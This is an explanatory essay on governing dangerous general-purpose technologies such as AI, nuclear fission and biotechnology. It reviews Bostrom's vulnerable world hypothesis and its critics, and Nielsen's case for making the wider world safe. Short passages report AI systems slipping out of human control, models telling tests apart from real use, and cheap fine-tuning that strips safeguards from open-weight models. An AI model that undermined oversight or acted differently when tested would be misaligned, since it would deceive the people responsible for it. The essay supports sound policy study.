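# Governing dangerous general-purpose technologies: AGI and the wider class

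## Useful technologies that could cause a catastrophe

Societies govern dangerous general-purpose technologies through laws, institutions and professional habits that try to keep the benefits of these inventions while preventing disasters. The usual examples are nuclear fission, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI). Each has valuable peaceful uses, and each could kill a very large number of people through malice or a bad enough mistake. Economists, arms control specialists, industrial accident researchers and AI researchers have all written about the problem, mostly using different terms.

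### General purpose, dual use, catastrophic potential

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote that such technologies spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving so that costs for their users keep falling, and make further invention easier, as electric motors did when they allowed engineers to redesign the factory. Jovanovic and Rousseau used these three characteristics to compare electricity with information technology and judged the two eras similar, while the economist Robert Gordon thought that information technology fell short of electricity. Technologies can have these characteristics to different degrees. AI clearly qualifies as a general-purpose technology, while nuclear fission barely does, because it has a few important uses but most industries never use it.

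A technology is dual-use if the same knowledge, material or equipment can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. *Existential threats beyond the bomb* (Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest, 2023) gives the example of DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. It helps researchers create better medicines and crops, but it could also help someone build an unusually lethal and infectious pathogen.

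Catastrophic potential is the capacity to cause mass death or lasting economic collapse on a global scale, though writers set different thresholds and there is no agreed number of deaths. Outside AI, *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* lists bioweapons worse than any disease so far, and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which one country might undertake alone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* records many real cases of fraud and cyberattack involving AI, but for catastrophic risk it finds limited real-world exposure and relies on expert judgement and tests of what systems can do. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a ruinous one. Arguments like his rely more on reasoning than on historical record because there is no series of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

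A kitchen of the 1970s shows how far the three properties can come apart. The knife in the drawer is dual use, but it will not end a civilisation and it has not transformed most industries. The refrigerator contained a coolant, a chlorofluorocarbon, that had a handful of uses and no value as a weapon. Leaking from a very large number of appliances and spray cans, such chemicals thinned the ozone layer that shields life on the whole planet from ultraviolet light. The wall socket delivers electricity, the textbook general-purpose technology, and a fault in it kills a household at worst. (General purpose without any dual use at all is hard to find, because armies plug things in too.)

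Dangerous technologies are difficult to govern when they are also hard to replace. Giving up chlorofluorocarbons cost fairly little because manufacturers could switch to other coolants, but a technology that most of the economy depends on has no such substitute. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes the resulting choice between using the technology, at the risk of a failure that civilisation may not survive, and going without the improvements it would make to people's lives.

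### Four routes to harm

A technology can do damage in several ways, and a rule that blocks one of them may do nothing about the rest.

Misuse is deliberate harm by a person, group or state that controls the technology. Rules against it govern people by setting who may buy the equipment or enter the laboratory, and who must explain an unusual order. Background checks make sense because misuse depends on intent.

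Accidents can happen without bad intent. The operators at Chernobyl did not intend the reactor fire and meltdown of 1986, and background checks on them would not have prevented it. Good engineering and routines reduce accidents. The most important measure is to have several layers of protection, so that one failure does not set off the next. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of experience, credits such layers for the good safety record of civil aviation and nuclear power. It also credits the small number of nuclear plants, the competence of the organisations that run them, and the habit of passing on lessons from small failures.

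Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for severe cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this requires a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to do so, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity. Screening customers is little help, since the customer may be well-meaning. The rules have to apply to the system itself, through tests before release and limits on what it can access. Those tests are less reliable than they look, because models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use. Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Some find them implausible, while others take human extinction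 seriously as an outcome.

Harm can also accumulate from many ordinary uses, each of them legal and close to harmless on its own. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares coal with the Chernobyl accident. About 35 people died soon after the accident, and a projected 4,000 or so of the five million people who received lower doses will have died early from cancer. Coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004 because of tighter controls. By these estimates, the worst civilian nuclear accident killed under a third as many people as one year of American coal. The article also claims that the country could replace its coal plants with Soviet-style reactors, suffer three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. On the 2010 figures it would still save lives, but only about 1,100, and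 this calculation leaves out the land that people had to abandon.

No single user of coal power did anything that a criminal law or a safety inspector would catch, so rules for accumulated harm target the total harm through caps, taxes or emission standards. For AI, Bengio and colleagues use the term "systemic risks" for those that arise from widespread deployment across society. One clinical study they cite found that after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, doctors had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

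These routes can overlap. Someone could instruct an AI system to escape human control, which starts as misuse and ends as loss of control. A DNA supplier that skips its checks out of carelessness may let a murderer buy from it. The distinction still matters when someone proposes a rule, because a rule that addresses one route may not address another. Licensing buyers, for example, will not reduce smog.

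### The Collingridge dilemma

However a technology might cause a catastrophe, rules for it tend to come at the wrong time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people could still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

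The first car makers, for example, could have chosen other engines and other rules of the road, but nobody could measure the smog from cars that did not yet exist. By the time anyone could measure it, millions of people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving, and whole industries had a stake in leaving things alone. Uncertainty creates another pressure. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody is sure how large a catch is safe, political forces push for the optimistic estimate, and the fishing fleet takes too many fish despite laws meant to prevent it.

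How disabling is the dilemma? Taken literally it would make all control of technology impossible, and the record refutes that. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that control has worked best in three situations:

- The technology is new but the danger works by familiar means. A novel engine still emits known chemicals.
- Engineers and officials have built precaution into the equipment and the daily routine.
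- The danger comes from the research itself, before anyone has deployed a product.

Control has been least successful where the causal mechanism was newly discovered, where the risk depended heavily on how people and governments responded, and where the technology consisted of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. General-purpose technologies fit this last description almost by definition.

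Past success is also of limited comfort because advocates of control in the environmental cases often lost at first and won later, when the harm had grown too large to dispute. As the article notes, this works if the damage is gradual and nature is forgiving. A technology with catastrophic potential may not allow a second attempt at control.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem called the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so waiting for proof leaves people exposed to those risks. Acting early is also risky, because a government can entrench an ineffective rule just as an industry can entrench a harmful product.

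Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that few of the many writers who cite it discuss them. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer designs that tolerate error, and to choose decisions that they could later correct. A system of many small units, for example, is easier to change than one that depends on a few huge ones. This advice suits power stations better than pathogens, since nobody can take back a self-copying organism after its release. Developers also cannot recall open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Genus and Stirling also take from Collingridge the point that, when a technology has no track record, knowledge from a class of similar decisions may still prevent a big mistake.

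### Chokepoints, verification and the offence-defence balance

Knowing about a danger helps little without a way to act on it. One way is to control a chokepoint, which is a scarce material, machine, supplier or skill that a dangerous use needs and that somebody can monitor or withhold. Uranium is the classic example. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that effective regimes mostly focus on physical assets, while controls on information are often necessary but not sufficient. These four cases are weak evidence for a general rule, especially since he chose them mainly because influential people already cite them in debates about AI. The conclusion is still plausible, because files are much easier to copy and spread than centrifuges. Chokepoints can also disappear.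 A few companies now make most synthetic DNA, but Seifert and colleagues warn that benchtop machines will let laboratories make their own.

Verification lets one party check that another is keeping its promises. Two states may both prefer a world without some weapon but keep building it because each fears the other will cheat. Inspections remove much of that fear if they would expose cheating in time for a response. They work best when the forbidden activity is large and distinctive, such as running a uranium enrichment plant, and badly when it resembles a permitted one. For example, a germ-weapons plant can use the same fermenters as a vaccine plant.

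The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with how hard it is to prevent that harm. For example, a software owner can use a program that finds flaws to repair them, but an attacker can use the same program to break in, so the outcome depends on who runs it first and how fast repairs reach everyone. A society can let a technology spread and rely on protection if defence is easy, but wide access is itself a danger if attack is easy. According to a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, attackers already have the advantage in biology, and AI may increase it. Bengio and colleagues also stress that it is hard to predict which way a new tool will shift the balance, even when people build it for defence.

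### Stewardship

Stewardship is continuing responsibility for a technology, from early research to use and disposal, on behalf of everyone it could harm. A ban, by contrast, is meant to settle the matter once. It makes people forgo the technology's benefits, which is the second half of Baum's dilemma, and it provides no way to manage the technology if it spreads anyway. A steward may forbid particular uses, even permanently, but remains responsible for the technology after either allowing or forbidding a use.

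Product regulation is narrower in a different way. Officials check each finished product, such as a drug or a toaster, against a standard, mainly to protect its users. This check comes too late for a danger that begins in the laboratory, and approving products one at a time can miss harm that builds up across all of them. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* counts research culture and self-governance among the forces that already steer technology, and objects to the usual picture in which governments either regulate science stringently or leave it alone.

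The programme proposed by Seifert and colleagues gives a fair idea of what stewardship would involve, though they do not call it that. Researchers would have to justify dual-use risks when they apply for grants and when they submit papers. Companies would open their internal safety tests to the authorities, regulators would plan for emergencies, laboratories would rehearse them, and developers would be legally liable for the consequences of what they sell. They also suggest that companies and funders spend a third of their resources on safety research, but offer no calculation to support that figure.

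"Stewardship" has no agreed meaning in this literature. Technology and Society's *A Mindset, an Ethos, and an Interdisciplinary Undertaking* reports on a conference about "technological stewardship" whose sessions ranged from care robots to water management and cyberwarfare. In the National Observer, "tech stewardship" is closer to a personal habit, such as a young programmer thinking about a product before rushing ahead with it. Neither use specifies who is responsible to whom. Genus and Stirling find a similar gap in the related literature on "responsible innovation", which covers anticipating problems and consulting the public in detail but tends to neglect accountability. A steward whom nobody can question or dismiss simply has power over a dangerous technology, so the definition needs to specify who appoints the steward and what the steward is responsible for.

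Should societies build such governance only for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or for every technology that is useful almost everywhere and could cause a catastrophe? AGI is an AI system that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

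## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an argument for governing the whole class that doesn't depend on knowing in advance which technology is dangerous. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and others are shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

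### Easy nukes

In his main example, Bostrom changes one fact of physics so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs, in 1933. Bostrom asks what Szilard could have done if bombs had been this easy to make.

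He could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. He might have persuaded the US government to ban nuclear physics, but the dismissed physicists would have speculated about the reason until some of them guessed it. Eventually someone would have published, perhaps sincerely believing that the ban was a mistake. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. If enough people can each take an unwise step on their own judgement, one of them probably will, even if they all mean well. Foreign scientists would have made the discovery anyway.

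In Bostrom's optimistic version, after the first few cities were destroyed, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries and enforced the ban with informants, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, order would have collapsed, and the fighting would have stopped only when nobody could build a bomb any more.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define that condition:

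- Weak preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly condemns.
- Weak global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

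Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

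Even if the hypothesis is true, civilisation could survive by leaving the semi-anarchic condition in time. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and thinks only that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Civilisation's survival so far does little to settle the question. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out that our being alive does not seem to rule out even a universe in which a typical region is sterilised every 10,000 years and Earth has been extremely lucky, because nobody is left in the unlucky regions to report on them.

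### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The standard example is "easy nukes". The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

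In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, even if none of them are fanatics. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", imagines a different Cold War. In reality, each superpower had missile submarines that were very hard to find and could be used to retaliate, so neither had much to gain from a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have come through fairly unscathed, and each side's fear of the other could have started a war. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could be a real case. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor.

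In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the world would warm by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No driver or power company could cause this alone, but each adds to the harm for ordinary reasons such as money and convenience.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, people examine a technology with ordinary care, go ahead, and through bad luck turn out to be wrong about its safety. They would have made the same decision even with perfect coordination. Scientists building the first atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed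 that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the mistake had been in the calculation about the atmosphere. His clearest example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Analysts give this a negligible chance, but their analysis could also contain a mistake.

Bostrom's typology has no separate type for loss of control, the route to harm specific to AI. Such a failure can fall under different types, which call for different remedies. If a developer released a system that did not follow instructions because rivals were close behind, the case would be Type-2a. If everyone had agreed to the release and misjudged the system, it would be Type-0.

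### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four general remedies, which the table applies to his four examples. The entries for strangelets partly extend his reasoning, since he says less about that case.

| Remedy | Easy nukes (Type 1) | Safe first strike (Type 2a) | Worse global warming (Type 2b) | Surprising strangelets (Type 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict technological development | Buys time if people see the danger coming | Buys time if people see the danger coming | Buys time if people see the danger coming | Little help against a hidden risk |
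| Change people's motives | Very little help | Some help, because few actors matter | Little help | No help, because nobody intends harm |
| Preventive policing | The main remedy | Unclear, and may make things worse | Helps in some cases | Little help |
| Global governance | Needed where a state refuses to police its people | The main remedy | The main remedy | Could hold back careless imitators |

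Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology because stopping invention almost everywhere is unrealistic and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. But he favours giving up particular lines of work, such as laser methods of enriching uranium that would make bomb material easier to produce. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones.

Bostrom uses a hypothetical bargain to show the limits of changing people's motives. In it, a private action saves each person who takes it a fixed share of their annual income, but civilisation collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough to hold out for 2%, that would prevent collapse only if the saving were between 1% and 2%.

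This leaves policing and global governance, which Bostrom thinks would together stabilise most vulnerabilities. Policing alone is not enough, because a government that perfectly controls its own citizens can still launch a first strike. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and persuade. Global governance also needs policing, because a treaty among governments cannot stop a lone attacker whom no police are watching.

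### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes what preventive policing at full strength might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound continuously, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer over an audio link or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. (The Orwellian names are deliberate.)

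Bostrom writes that if the price of continuous surveillance fell to around US$140 per person per year, the whole world could be watched for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate, and he gives no breakdown of it. He expects large savings on police, courts and prisons.

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because the system would take many years to build, while a dangerous laboratory result could pass from a journal to a popular blog within days. He suggests that states might build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and that someone might switch it on.

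He concedes other dangers. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. People who felt they were always being recorded might become bland and cautious. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a pernicious ideology captured it, there might be no rival system left to show that a better way exists. As one safeguard, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need. He leaves open how well this would work in practice and whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the dangers.

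Mistaken arrests would be a large problem even without a tyrant. Bostrom expects that, after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from attempting such destruction. In a population of eight billion, one in a million would be 8,000 plotters, and a hundred innocent prisoners for each plotter would be 800,000 people.

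### How risk grows with the number of capable people

The case for watching everyone rests on a calculation. Suppose that N people could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Nobody has measured N or p, but as an illustration, if a million people have the capability and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk is about 9.5%, and the risk over ten years is about 63%. With only ten thousand capable people, the yearly risk is about 0.1%.

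Sotos (2017) used the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilisation with advanced biotechnology would last. To estimate N, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and found about 180,000 people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The results below for all three groups use the one in ten million chance, which Sotos says an earlier model by Cooper also used.

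| Capable people | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years | Time until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 693 years |
| 180,000 | 1.8% | 16% | 39 years |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 7 years |

The middle row is uncertain. In Sotos's model, a person is capable only if they can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a civilisation-ending scale. Five papers on genetics do not show that a person can do this, and nobody has yet described the technique.

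All three rows also assume that people act independently. Suppose instead that everyone's chance depends on whether a particular weapon design works. There is a 90% chance that it does not, in which case p is zero for everybody, and a 10% chance that it does, in which case p is one in a million. The average is still one in ten million. For a million people, though, the yearly risk drops from 9.5% to 6.3% and the ten-year risk drops from 63% to 10%, because a design that does not work fails for everyone every year.

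Differences between individuals have the opposite effect, but a tiny one. Sotos warns that civilisation will survive for less time than his formula predicts if p varies around its average. This holds only when some people are more dangerous than others, not when the uncertainty is shared, as with the weapon design. Even if one person in the million posed all the danger, with a 10% chance of acting each year, the yearly risk would rise only from 9.5% to 10%.

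Imitation matters most when devastation takes many attacks, as it does with easy nukes. Suppose attacks average one every ten years. If the attackers act independently, a year with a hundred attacks will practically never happen. If they copy each other, so that a hundred attacks happen together once every thousand years on average, the average number of attacks is unchanged, but any given year has a 0.1% chance of a hundred attacks. Bostrom expects imitation because everyone would know after the first explosion that such an attack was possible.

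The formula seems to conflict with one of Bostrom's figures. Halving the number of dangerous people cuts the yearly risk in the example from 9.5% to 4.9%, but he thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The results differ because the formula applies when one attacker is enough. Bostrom does not know whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands, so he spreads his belief evenly over several powers of ten. Halving the residual then helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of a range three powers wide and 5% of a range six powers wide.

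### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger from individuals is growing. His November 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, replied to an early version of the paper. He wrote that many people in the tech world warn that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking, but that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, who plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no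 strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

The best answer is that Bostrom is worried about a sudden jump, which a smooth trend would not reveal. Nobody could have predicted nuclear fission from a chart of weapons drawn in 1933. But if the historical record cannot count against the hypothesis, it cannot be used to estimate how probable the hypothesis is either, and Bostrom says the strength of his case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to that probability.

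Also, Hanson's point about trends applies only to small actors. Nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions are dangerous even without lone fanatics. If he is right, the argument for global governance is largely unaffected, but the argument for freedom tags loses most of its support.

Hanson's other objection concerns strong governance. Bostrom says almost nothing about its downsides because they are already well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in the future should also look for new harms. He repeats the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law", and he thinks policymakers have already responded badly to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology. One defence of Bostrom is that the powers he asks for are narrow, though this works only if they stay narrow after somebody has them. They cover acts that nearly everybody condemns and disputes between states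 that could end in devastation, and he does not need a world government that settles trade or tax policy.

### Totalitarianism as a catastrophe of its own

The economist Bryan Caplan gave a reason to doubt that they would, well before Bostrom's paper. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he argued that totalitarian regimes last only if they solve the problem of succession. As long as free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. A world government would have no such rivals, so Caplan considered movement towards one the great political danger. He saw the technological danger as anything that made succession easier to control, which would presumably include a camera worn by every potential successor. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people can now escape a bad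 government by moving abroad, but could not emigrate from a world government.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation leaves out most of this harm. A permanent world tyranny that killed fewer than 15% of the population and kept the economy running would not meet it. Such a tyranny would count under a stricter version of the hypothesis, which he mentions but does not adopt, because that version covers both extinction and permanent damage to humanity's future. A comparison of his remedies with the disasters they are supposed to prevent should use the same standard for both.

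The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks that tyranny would also create more of the people the police are looking for. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Tighter surveillance could therefore create more enemies, who would seem to justify tightening it further.

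A novel is weak evidence of how people become terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo, one of the two groups that Bostrom cites as having sought nuclear and biological weapons, grew up in democratic Japan. Surveillance is also self-defeating only if it provokes many more attempts. If police stop 90% of attempts, surveillance still reduces successful attacks unless it makes attempts more than ten times as frequent. If they stop only half, a doubling of attempts cancels the benefit. Ćirković's worry is therefore most serious for a system that is oppressive but not very good at catching people, as many real police states are.

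Ćirković makes two proposals, which add to Bostrom's framework more than they criticise it. The first is to deradicalise potential attackers and resist totalitarian movements. By Bostrom's figures this would remove only a small part of the risk, though Ćirković says gaining even a little time would be immensely helpful. The second is to map which technologies lead to which, so that researchers can identify the black balls and avoid developing them. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without memorising every part. Such a map could also guide attackers, and Bostrom warns that even risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information.

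The partial measures in Bostrom's paper offer a better answer to the fear of tyranny. A new black ball might at first require special equipment and training, so only workers in certain laboratories could use it for some years. Screening those workers and controlling access to the equipment would keep the number of capable people, N, small without any surveillance of the general public. In the illustrative calculation, reducing N from a million to ten thousand cuts the yearly risk from 9.5% to 0.1%. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures like these, but adds that they cover only some scenarios and might be temporary, since techniques tend to become easier.

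### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously, but in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) he contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the claim that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if it remains semi-anarchic. He regards the two as ends of a continuum and thinks most people assume a friendly world without arguing for it.

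Neither can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies. Even if a cheap invention wiped everyone out, that would not prove that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. Trying to prove that such inventions exist is also a bad idea, since the most convincing proof would be a working recipe. Nielsen admits that the puzzle attracts him as a scientist, but says that scientists should resist that attraction.

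Nielsen offers reasons to think a vulnerable world is possible. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each under a thin protective coat. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and would find the idea absurd. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so someone who understood the chemistry could set the deserts alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark. (He made only basic checks of the chemistry.) The example is also a reply to the argument that anything so easy would already have happened by accident. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter ever occur by chance, but someone who understands the chemistry can produce the dangerous one directly.

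Because a direct test is impossible, it is more practical to ask narrower questions about each technology, such as how many people could misuse it, what equipment they would need, and how quickly others could respond. The answers can change. Nielsen originally thought that whether such recipes exist depends only on the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology, but he later realised that circumstances matter too. Whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a vulnerability ends once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. A vaccine or a better building material can therefore turn a black ball grey, even after everyone knows how to make the weapon.

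## Should governance cover AGI alone or all dangerous technologies?

### Von Neumann and Joy

The case for governing the whole class is older than the debate about AGI. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on both the atomic bomb and early computers, published "Can We Survive Technology?", an essay that *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes at length. Most of von Neumann's examples were nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate, but he meant the argument to apply to technology in general. He thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that the most useful may also be the most destabilising. Earlier societies, he argued, could absorb a disruptive invention by expanding into new territory, but the newest inventions affected the whole planet and left nowhere to expand.

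Von Neumann had no grand remedy and thought it unreasonable to ask for one. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He expected people to achieve only relative safety, through a long series of small, correct decisions. He took some comfort that humanity had come through earlier tests, after varying amounts of trouble.

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached a different conclusion in *Wired* magazine. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robots because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and because a small group could use them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research and the knowledge that came with them. Von Neumann had already raised the objection that if nobody can separate the useful from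 the harmful, giving up a dangerous line of research also means giving up its benefits.

Joy and von Neumann both considered the whole class of dangerous technologies, but they disagreed about method. Joy wanted to stop certain knowledge from coming into existence, while von Neumann expected people to live with it. Writers today disagree about method at least as much as about scope, and the two disagreements are easy to confuse.

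### Nielsen's argument from fire

Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for the broad view. It starts from the claim that any deep enough understanding of nature is dual use. Quantum mechanics, for example, made both semiconductors and nuclear weapons possible. Similarly, researchers who design viruses to deliver gene therapies need to control immune reactions and patient death rates, and someone who can lower these can often raise them. Nielsen offers this as a rule of thumb. It fits the atomic bomb badly, because a chain reaction depends on passing a threshold rather than on adjusting a quantity up or down. He also thinks only experience can show whether deeper understanding does more good than harm.

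The claim is more convincing for basic science than for products. Giving up chlorofluorocarbons, for example, did not require anyone to suppress any chemistry.

Nielsen then argues that safeguards inside a single system do not last. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained an AI model called Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes and left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model is very bad at producing viruses that infect people. But the institute released the model and its training code openly, and warns in its paper that further training might undo the protection. Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would. He also cites an experiment on language models in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open-weight model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Even if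 engineers invented a safeguard that nobody could remove, he expects that armies and companies would build systems without it, often for reasons that look compelling.

Both examples involve open-weight models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close customers' accounts, so the evidence that safeguards fail is weaker for closed models. These controls protect people only until someone else releases an equally capable open-weight model.

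If the safeguards fail, people have to make the surrounding world safe. Nielsen's model is fire. Societies wrote building codes, developed flame-resistant materials, installed alarms and paid for fire brigades, rather than waiting for matches that couldn't burn down houses. He says the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety in 2014, or over $900 per person, though the study he cites measures the total cost of fire, so part of that may be damage. As one biological equivalent, he suggests buildings that protect the people inside from pathogens. These may be less expensive than they sound. He passes on the observation that laboratory space built to contain airborne pathogens costs very roughly $1,000 per square foot, about the same as property in San Francisco.

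The comparison overlooks a safeguard that match makers built into their product. A safety match lights only on the strip on its box, which prevents some accidents but doesn't stop arson. Safeguards in AI models may likewise prevent some accidents without stopping deliberate misuse. People also had many chances to learn from fire. Cities burned down repeatedly while people developed building codes, and there were always other cities where they could apply the lessons. An engineered pandemic might not leave survivors with the means to develop better rules.

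### Why markets supply some kinds of safety

Nielsen uses the phrase "the supply of safety" for the work of preventing people from discovering or deploying technologies that could end civilisation. Markets do some of this work on their own. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years, which he credits to the industry's strong commercial incentive to avoid crashes. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where users quickly taught it racial slurs. He thinks this embarrassment helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop training methods that suppress such behaviour. In his view, most technical alignment, the engineering that makes an AI system do what its developers and users intend, is also safety that markets supply. Customers will pay for it, so it also speeds up the spread of AI.

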